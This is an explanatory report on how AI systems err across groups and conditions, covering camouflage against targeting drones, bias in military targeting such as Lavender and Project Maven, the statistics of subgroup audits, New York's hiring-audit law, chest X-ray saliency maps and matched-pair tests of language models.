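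Camouflage is a way to cause covariate shift deliberately. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, June 2026) described the vivid stripes on Russian vehicles. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the lab, explained that the vehicles no longer resembled the images used to train the drones' models. Ukraine could retrain the models on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, but Russia could then change the pattern. A Ukrainian weapon maker told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works well in large offensives where the targets are not camouflaged.

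Developers can miss the decline if they test a model only on images from before the war. Suppose the model recognises 90% of plain vehicles and 30% of striped ones, and the enemy paints stripes on another 10% of its vehicles every month. After six months, 60% have stripes, and the model recognises 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54% of all the vehicles, but tests on the old images still show 90%.

CSIS cites an estimate that new or updated software typically takes 6 to 18 months to get permission to run on US government networks. Some defence programmes have a standing approval that lets them release updates much faster. Pierson argues that the usual process freezes a model when officials approve it, and wants officials to approve retraining in advance.

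### Retraining in the field

The military's main answer to these failures is that it can update its models quickly. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how, during the war in Ukraine, American staff gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv, and asked their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover. By May 2022, about three months after the invasion, the Americans were frequently giving Ukraine the locations of possible targets, and on one day they sent 267.

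The NGA also learned from the war. In May 2023 an official said that the agency now trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment, which it had not usually done before the war, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*. At the same event, the agency's director declined for security reasons to detail how the military was using Maven.

Ukraine has an advantage in collecting local images because the war is on its territory. By December 2024, its systems had gathered about two million hours of battlefield video, International Policy Digest reports. Ukraine has trained publicly available models on its classified data, and the resulting systems often need one or two drones to hit a target instead of eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025).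 That figure describes whole weapon systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from local images.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) says Maven has also become much more useful since 2024. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using its software matched the work of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. However, that comparison measures productivity, and a team can process targets quickly even if the software recognises them poorly. CSIS gives no new accuracy figures for snow or unfamiliar terrain.

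Retraining also requires images of the new conditions, so it can't help much in the first days of a war. The Wire China quotes Manson as saying the recovery in Ukraine took time, even though the engineers worked overnight. The United States was not itself fighting Russia and could collect satellite images fairly freely. In a war with China, it might lose some of its satellites and need accurate models from the start.

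The US military has therefore tried to gather images in advance. In 2023 it began a large effort to photograph Chinese ships, and it has since shown its most senior officer an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson says that accuracy is still lower than anyone would like and that target recognition on board drones has not yet succeeded. On a small drone boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can make the algorithm lose track of a ship. A second camera could solve that problem, though more pictures of destroyers may not.

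## Whom military targeting systems mistake for a threat or fail to see

Armed forces also use AI to find people, who are harder than ships or tanks to classify as targets or non-targets. SIPRI describes two ways bias in such a system can harm civilians. The system can mistake them for fighters, which SIPRI calls misidentification, or overlook them when staff estimate who would be hurt in an attack, which SIPRI calls a failure to identify.

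No military has published rates of these mistakes by gender, age or religion, so most of the evidence is inferred from civilian systems. SIPRI drew its examples from the literature, five interviews and a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025, where 15 experts discussed invented cases. The examples show how bias could lead to an unlawful attack, but nobody outside the armed forces knows how often it does.

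### Three rules that depend on recognising people

Three principles of international humanitarian law, the law of war, depend on telling people apart correctly, though the law never mentions bias. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. It also protects combatants who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

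In SIPRI's view, whether a biased mistake violates the rules of distinction or proportionality depends largely on whether the attacker could reasonably have foreseen the bias. An autonomous weapon's mistakes harm people directly, because it selects and attacks targets without further human action, while a decision support system's mistakes do harm only if the people it informs act on them. People may well act on them, because they tend to rely too much on a computer's output, which is known as automation bias.

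### Civilians mistaken for fighters

Many armed groups don't wear uniforms, so developers have to decide which behaviour suggests that someone is a fighter. If the training data represent the enemy as groups of young men carrying weapons, the software may classify men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, as lawful targets. Sex, age and culture all contribute to this mistake, so the risk falls almost entirely on young men in places where people hunt in groups or celebrate with gunfire.

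Weapons and the company people keep are proxies here, as language and postcode can be in a benefits system. Bruun and Bo, in their SIPRI report, give the example of prepaid phone cards, which a developer might treat as a sign of the enemy although many migrant workers use them. Suppose a district has 10,000 long-term residents and 10,000 migrant workers, with 100 fighters in each group. Suppose also that 90% of the fighters in each group have prepaid phones, as do 10% of the other residents and 60% of the other migrants. A system that flags every prepaid phone will flag 990 residents and 5,940 migrants who aren't fighters. About 1 in 12 of the flagged residents is a fighter, but only 1 in 67 of the flagged migrants. A real system would combine many signs, but that helps only if the other signs don't also point to migrants.

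The software may also misread people with disabilities. If it has no data on how they behave, it could classify shouting or a failure to respond as hostile.

One workshop case involved a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its developers had programmed it not to attack anyone holding both arms above their head. Several participants objected that people in some cultures surrender in other ways, and SIPRI adds that datasets contain few examples of surrender because surrender is rare. The participants broadly agreed that it would be unlawful to use a weapon against people if it could not recognise local ways of surrendering.

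Targeting software may also misjudge buildings. An arms depot is a military target by its nature, but a house becomes one only through how people use it, for example as a temporary command post. Software that judges a house partly by who comes and goes may mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

Experts disagree about how general a description of the enemy can be before using it violates the principle of distinction. Some argue that the law requires a judgment about each person in context, which a profile such as "armed young men in a group" can't provide. Others say that the law leaves armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI takes a middle position and considers a criterion unlawful if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors.

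The duty to take precautions is easier to breach, because negligence can be enough. SIPRI suggests that an army could breach it by collecting training data only from Western media, and that staff would breach it by acting on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further. So an army that never tests its software for bias can't count on ignorance as a defence.

### Civilians missing from the estimate

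Software that detects civilians near a target could save lives. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, says AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian casualties. But software that overlooks some groups can make an attack look safer for civilians than it is.

SIPRI's main example is a system that doesn't detect people in wheelchairs because its training images include none. The example is plausible but untested. In the civilian image experiments, models did badly on some groups that were rare in the training images and well on others, so an army would have to test its own system on pictures of people in wheelchairs.

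Another example is a system that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present. Suppose it detects 24 phones around a building and assumes that 80% of people carry one, so it estimates 30 people. In a poor district where only 30% carry a phone, the true number is 80, and a commander may approve an attack they would have rejected had they known this.

The estimate can also become less accurate during a war. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict. A system that misses half of them would overlook about 8% of the population in peacetime and as much as 15% in the conflict, even if its software stayed the same. If it also recommends weapons and treats a man's body as the standard, it may underestimate the injuries to children or pregnant women.

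When an estimate leaves civilians out, the commander judges proportionality by weighing the military advantage against too small a number. But proportionality requires only a reasonable forecast, so a commander who trusted the estimate of 30 may not have violated it. The army that chose to count phones is harder to excuse, since it could have found out how many people in the district own one. SIPRI argues that leaving whole groups of people out of the data would breach the duty to take precautions.

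One rule in the law of war prohibits "adverse distinction", which means treating people worse because of their race, religion, sex or a similar trait. The ban can also cover identical treatment, such as serving all prisoners the same meals regardless of their religious diets. It clearly protects prisoners and others in the power of a warring party, but states and lawyers have not settled whether it also applies to attacks. If it does, using a system that consistently overlooks a minority could be unlawful for that reason too.

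### The women who fight

Targeting software can also miss a lawful target. For example, a weapon trained only on images of male fighters may fail to recognise women who fight. SIPRI sets this kind of error aside and considers it a military problem without humanitarian risk.

Failing to recognise women as fighters could be a considerable military disadvantage. Suppose 10 of 100 fighters are women, and a system recognises 80% of the men but only 20% of the women. It finds 74 of the 100, so its overall rate barely reflects how poorly it recognises women. If the enemy notices and raises the number of women to 30 of the 100, the system finds only 62.

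Civilians might be more affected than SIPRI assumes. Software that has learned to associate fighting with men could also flag more male civilians as threats. Soldiers who know it misses female fighters might start suspecting women on weaker evidence.

### Lavender and the check for men

The best-known reporting on a real system concerns Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. Abraham revealed the details in April 2024 in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine. The system selected people by their apparent links to Hamas and at one stage had identified 37,000, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

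Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), reports that early in the war officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining why someone was on them. One source said they usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man. They did this even though they knew Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were marked in error.

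The Israeli military disputes part of this account, saying that the software only advises and that people make the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) reports that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an officer can formally make a decision and still contribute almost nothing to it. One intelligence source told reporters that he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond giving his approval.

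Checking a target's sex catches very few mistakes. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 people listed by mistake, 10 of them women. Removing those 10 leaves 90 mistakes among 990 names, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%, and everyone still wrongly listed is a man. The check would also remove any woman who really was a fighter.

The officers treated men and women differently on purpose, whereas SIPRI describes unintended bias. Whether Lavender itself was biased is unknown, because no published figures break down its errors by sex, age or district. The reported 10% error rate comes from anonymous sources and depends on who counts as a member of an armed group.

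### Project Maven in Somalia

The US military brought Project Maven to Somalia in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined civilian harm before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
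|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that hurt civilians also rose, but this could be due to chance, because there were about 9 such strikes before Maven and just over 30 afterwards.

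According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars collects its data from US military statements, news reports, photos, videos, social media and internal military documents. Its totals depend heavily on which reports it accepts. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only cases with fair evidence or US confirmation. The US military has confirmed 5. The minimum figures in the table total 104 for four years, more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the new analysis probably includes weaker reports.

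Maven may not have caused the rise in deaths, because the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Strikes had already surged in the spring of 2017, months before Maven arrived.

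Maven may still have contributed, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. A fair test would compare strikes made with and without it under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and may not always know. After a strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student in February 2024, a US official said that Maven had helped to find the targets hit that night. The military later told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved in the strike that killed the student.

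Shabibi finds no evidence for supporters' claim that the Maven Smart System reduced civilian harm. Palantir, the company behind the system, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

Even if Maven caused some of the deaths, the figures would not show whether it was biased against any group. Researchers would also need to know how often the software wrongly flagged men and women, or members of different clans, and how many of each were in view. Casualty records can also hide mistakes about men. If an army counts every man it kills as a militant, a farmer whom the software misidentified as a fighter is not counted among the civilian dead.

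During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, Shabibi reports. The commander on the ground called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that the people inside were enemies.

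### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. The strike killed more than 165 people, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Many observers suspected AI was involved, because the US military was using Maven on a large scale to choose targets.

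The evidence points mainly to outdated data. The school had once been part of a military base. According to a preliminary assessment described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American intelligence maps did not show that it had long been a civilian building. The site then got onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times in March 2026 that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

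Later reporting gave AI a larger role, but not the main one. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased internal Pentagon review. Investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline overstates the finding, since they named AI as only one of several causes.

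凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the review, says that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which makes the software, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

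The error was in the record of the building and would have endangered anyone inside, whatever their age, sex or religion, so it was not demographic bias. Adding more children to Maven's training images would not have corrected it. The mistake matters for the duty to verify targets because the correct information was available. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

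## Measuring errors group by group

Developers and armed forces often publish no error rates by subgroup, although the arithmetic is simple once a tester has the model's answers, the correct answers and a record of who belongs to which group. It is much harder to get all of these for enough people. An audit by subgroup has five steps:

1. Choose the groups before looking at any results, including intersections such as women over 65.
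2. Obtain trustworthy labels for cases from every group.
3. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and precision for each group, and check whether the model's stated probabilities come true.
4. Report a confidence interval with every figure.
5. Repeat the test where people will use the model.

Measuring errors for intersections of groups, such as young women, can reveal differences that average out in broader groups. Suppose a model is right for 90% of young women and older men, but for only 70% of young men and older women. If the four groups are equally large, accuracy is 80% for men, women, young people and older people alike.

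Errors in test labels can make a good model look useless. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on the NIH chest X-rays. It averaged an AUC of 82% on 720 Californian X-rays that panels of radiologists had labelled. Rafferty and Rajan's networks, also trained on the NIH images, had averaged only 51% on Californian images with labels that software had mostly extracted from written reports. The studies differed in other ways too, but the labels probably explain part of the gap. The newer network did better on Vietnamese X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists, than on NIH images (89% against 83% for the same ten findings).

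A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. It can be well calibrated overall but not within any group. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 men and 1,000 women a 20% risk of a disease, and 100 of the men and 300 of the women turn out to have it. Overall, 20% had the disease, as predicted. But the true risk was 10% for the men and 30% for the women, so a doctor who relied on the model would overtreat men and undertreat women.

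### Why small groups defeat an audit

If a model is right in 20 of 25 cases, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The model could be poor or very good for this group, and the test can't tell which. With 2,500 cases and the same measured accuracy, the interval runs from about 78% to 82%. For large samples, the distance from the measured accuracy to either end of the interval is roughly:

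margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of cases)

Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases. (Small samples need a correction, which is why the first interval is lopsided.)

Sensitivity depends only on people who have the condition, so the estimate for a group often rests on far fewer people than the group contains. If 5% of a group of 500 patients are ill, it rests on 25 cases. Several cases from one person also provide less information than the same number from different people, which further weakens the result for the youngest readers in the Bambara test. Chapagai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole patients instead of single images when they calculated their intervals.

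Comparing two groups takes even more data. A tester needs about 900 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and 85% accuracy. So an audit that finds no significant gap between a small group and a larger one has not shown that the model works equally well for both.

Splitting a test set by several traits at once leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, five age bands, six religions and ten regions make 600 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people has an average of about 17 in each. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real gaps exist, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap is about 64%.

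One remedy is to collect extra cases from small groups. A tester could label 1,000 cases from each group, whatever its size, and weight the results by the groups' true shares when calculating the overall average. If a group has too few members, the tester can pool data from several years or hospitals, but this may hide differences between them.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with perfect data, testers have to decide which figures should be equal. Four criteria are common:

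- equal selection rates, so that the model says yes to the same share of each group
- equal error rates, meaning the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate (the share of non-cases that the model wrongly flags)
- equal precision, so that a yes is right equally often in each group
- calibration within each group

A model usually can't meet all of these criteria when base rates differ between groups. Suppose a model has 80% precision and 80% sensitivity in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the condition is more common in one group.

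| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the condition | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A healthy person in the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. No developer chose this difference. It follows from the other figures:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

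If sensitivity and precision are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates are equal, the model never raises a false alarm, or it finds nobody. Selection rates also differ here, since the model flags 50% of the first group and 20% of the second.

Equalising the false positive rates would create a different inequality. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy people in the second group and still found 160 of the ill ones, it would raise 160 false alarms. Precision would fall to 50%, so a positive result would be much weaker evidence of illness in this group.

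Calibration causes a similar problem. If a risk score is calibrated in two groups, its average must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. A single threshold will then usually flag a larger share of healthy people in that group than in the other.

The choice of which error rate to focus on should depend on which mistake does the most harm. In cancer screening, a missed tumour can be fatal, which is a reason to compare sensitivity first. For welfare checks, Amsterdam chose to equalise wrongful flags across groups. Testers should still publish the other error rates, because equalising one can make the others less equal.

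Label bias can also make the recorded base rates wrong, and the error carries over to every criterion that uses the labels. Of the four criteria, only equal selection rates can be checked without labels. This makes it convenient in hiring, where nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

### Selection-rate ratios in New York

Hiring audits usually divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that the selection method may have a disparate impact.

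New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit of these ratios and publish a summary. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age or religion, so software that rejected every applicant over 50 could have perfect ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

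For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 with audit reports and 13 with the required notices to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it applies to them. It applies only if the software's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule other conclusions, so two firms with identical software can have different duties. Employers who know their ratios are bad also have a reason not to publish them, so the published audits may not be typical.

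Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or a combination of race and sex, so a comparison by sex alone would have missed them.

The audits had serious weaknesses even when they followed the rules. The rules allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a firm can publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used "test data" instead of records of real use, and in some of these audits a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

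For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group scoring above the median, but employers may interview only those near the top. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The share of women above the median is then about 0.85 times the share of men, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio falls to about 0.66, which fails.

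Missing data make the results even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. If the example with 100 men and 100 women also had 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 ÷ 150 (if all 50 were women and none advanced) to 90 ÷ 150 (if all 50 were women and all advanced). With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data. Under extreme assumptions about those applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

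The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes and has since gained money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises employers to expect tougher enforcement.

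US federal policy is moving away from disparate impact liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, has proposed withdrawing the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, according to *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department called the agency's approach to disparate impact unconstitutional. That opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still be liable, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

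### Searching for groups nobody listed

Measuring errors only for a preset list of groups can miss an important one. In the enlarged-heart test by Bissoto and colleagues, grouping similar X-rays revealed much larger gaps than comparing men with women.

To find such clusters, testers usually have an algorithm group images that a network represents similarly, then calculate the error rate in each group. They examine the worst groups to work out what the images have in common. For written records, they can train a small decision tree to predict the model's mistakes, which gives readable rules such as "women over 70, portable scanner".

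Searching for clusters with high error rates can produce false discoveries. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% everywhere and an algorithm sorts 2,500 cases into 100 clusters of 25. There is more than an 80% chance that at least one cluster will have a measured accuracy of 60% or less. Testers should therefore use one set of cases to find suspicious clusters and another to confirm them.

A confirmed cluster may share a technical or clinical feature rather than a demographic one, for example images from one scanner, or patients with chest drains, as in the study by Olesen and colleagues. Testers still have to check whether some patient groups are overrepresented in it. If they are, fixing the scanner problem may also narrow the gap in error rates between patient groups.

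### New hospitals without labels

A hospital that has just bought a model often has no labelled images of its own, and a model's performance can fall sharply from one country to another. As a safeguard, some developers offer saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the areas of an image that most influenced the model's answer. They hope that a doctor who sees that the model relied on the wrong area will distrust the result.

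Chapagai and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether such maps help to detect mistakes. They trained two networks, one conventional and one transformer (a newer design), on NIH images from Maryland. They then examined 303,768 decisions by each network on X-rays from Maryland, California and Hanoi. For every decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

concentration = share of the highlighting inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

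If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the highlighting, the concentration is 1.6. Highlighting spread evenly over the image gives 1.

Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital, and concentration was a poor warning signal for them. AUC measures how well a signal separates correct findings from false alarms, with 50% equal to guessing. For the conventional network, concentration's AUC was 48% in Maryland, 49% in California and 62% in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold, did better at all three sites, with 65%, 61% and 69%. Adding concentration to an error detector based on confidence improved it too little to matter for either network.

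In Hanoi, adding it made the conventional network's error detector worse. The detector had learned in Maryland to treat more concentrated maps as a sign of error, because findings with such maps were slightly more likely to be wrong there, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. A hospital without labels could not have noticed this reversal.

The maps probably fail because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the model uses the right part of the image but misclassifies it. The study tested only one way of summarising the maps and did not observe radiologists using them, so doctors might still find useful information in the maps that this measure misses. But the maps were also poor at locating disease. On Californian images, the brightest point of the conventional network's map fell inside the diseased area 58% of the time, compared with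 89% for points marked by radiologists.

Confidence is more useful than map concentration for filtering out false alarms, but its value is limited. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the conventional network's positive findings reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. Confidence can also fail badly in new conditions, as it did in the US Air Force's missile test.

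The old thresholds failed at the new hospitals even where the networks still ranked patients well. In California, the conventional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to less than 1%, although its AUC for that finding was 83%. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample before a hospital uses a model. The sample needs labels, so someone at the hospital has to read some X-rays independently.

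Without labels, a hospital can still track how often the model flags men, women, younger patients and older patients, and compare each rate with the one in the developer's tests. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, because the model might be failing, or the disease might only be more common among the hospital's patients.

### Repeated local tests

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that one successful external validation guarantees very little, although developers often present it as proof that a model is ready for use elsewhere. The validation shows only that the model worked for one population, in one place and during one period. Researchers tend to choose test data because they are available, not because they resemble the patients of the next hospital to buy the model.

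Their main example is a program from Epic, an American maker of medical records software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 73% to 83% from three health systems. Later studies found 60% to 64%. Epic then announced that it would adapt a new version to each hospital's patients.

Youssef and colleagues also doubt that a model should work equally well everywhere if it uses information about how a hospital operates. A model that predicts which patients will return to hospital may depend on when doctors discharge people and who cares for them at home. The researchers say they would be suspicious if it did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

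They propose replacing external validation with repeated local tests. A hospital first tries the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording predictions without showing them to staff, and compares them with what happened to the patients. Developers use these data to adjust the model, and the hospital repeats the tests for as long as the model is in use. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, a shorter version of the argument, Youssef and colleagues add that fairness depends partly on what staff do with a prediction. If nurses respond to alarms faster on one ward than on another, patients can get unequal care even when the predictions are equally accurate, and only a local study would detect this.

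The case against relying on a single test is strong, but Youssef and colleagues go too far when they suggest that external validation may not be necessary. A model that fails in several other hospitals is a poor choice, and a buyer would want to know that before paying for a local trial. They also cite the intensive-care study by Singh and colleagues to show how much performance shifts, but the typical loss in that study was small.

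Local tests also have too few cases for small groups. Suppose a hospital sees 40 patients a month from a religious minority, and 5% of them have the disease. The hospital would need about a year to collect 25 cases, and its sensitivity estimate would still be very uncertain. By then the developer may have changed the model. Hospitals could pool their results to get larger samples, which is a form of external validation. The most sensible approach is to use large external tests to look for gaps between groups and local tests to check thresholds and calibration.

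### When nobody recorded religion or ethnicity

An audit by religion requires knowing people's religion, and most hospitals, employers and benefits offices have incomplete records of it or none. Testers sometimes infer it from names, but wrong guesses make a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of a religious minority of 1,000 people and 10% of a majority of 9,000. A tester uses a program that guesses religion from names. It recognises 80% of the minority but also assigns 5% of the majority to it. The inferred minority has 800 real members and 450 others, and the model is wrong for about 23% of them. Its error rate for the inferred majority is about 10.5%, so the tester measures a gap of about 12 points instead of 20. The measured gap can be even less accurate if the model being tested also uses names, because people with typical minority names may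 then get worse results than other members of the minority.

Data on American workers' race, ethnicity and sex may become scarcer. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large American companies to report it each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the agency's chair had argued the reports could encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their workforce, while opponents said the reports help to uncover discrimination. Local Law 144 takes its categories from the companies' reports, so New York may have to define its own.

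European law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex, age or nationality. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, use this data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. A benefits office can now rely on the exception to check whether software it bought makes more mistakes about people of one religion than about others.

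Testers may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must replace names with codes or use similar protections, limit and document access, and record why they needed the data. They may not pass the data to anyone else and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 that such use still be allowed only when strictly necessary, National Law Review reports.

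Some of these safeguards make good audits harder. New York requires an independent auditor, but the ban on access by other parties could prevent an organisation from giving one the data. Deleting the data protects people from leaks, but an office that wants to repeat the test a year later may have to collect it again.

The wider exception allows audits but doesn't require them or oblige anyone to reveal their religion. Applicants who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, which would leave the audit with few cases from the people it is meant to protect. Testers of language models can often avoid this problem by using invented people who differ only in their stated identity.

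## Testing language models with matched pairs

Testers can't measure error rates for requests such as salary advice or a bedtime story, because these have no correct answer. They instead use matched pairs, comparing a model's answers to two requests that differ in one identity detail. Economists have long tested employers the same way, by sending them invented job applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name.

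### From one case to a measured gap

Suppose a model rates requests for emergency grants from 0 to 1, and a charity wants to know whether it treats older people differently. A tester writes a request from a 35-year-old tenant who has fallen behind on the rent, then copies it and changes the age to 70. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get different ratings. The tester sends each version ten times, averages the ratings and subtracts the younger tenant's average from the older one's. A result of −0.04 means the older tenant's average was 0.04 lower.

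One request is weak evidence, so the tester repeats the test with several hundred requests about different problems. If 400 requests give an average difference of −0.02 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Many testers use ready-made cases, such as DiscrimEval's 70 scenarios, which each ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person. Combining these with nine ages, three genders and five races gives 9,450 prompts, as *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains. Testers usually compare the logarithms of the odds of a favourable answer, a method that *DeFrame* (2026) describes. On this scale, a fall from 98% to 96% is much larger than one from 52% to 50%, because it doubles the number of unfavourable answers.

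A model's answers can differ without bias. For example, an exercise plan for an 80-year-old should differ from one for a 25-year-old. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore includes a separate evaluation of whether a model still adapts its answer when the attribute matters.

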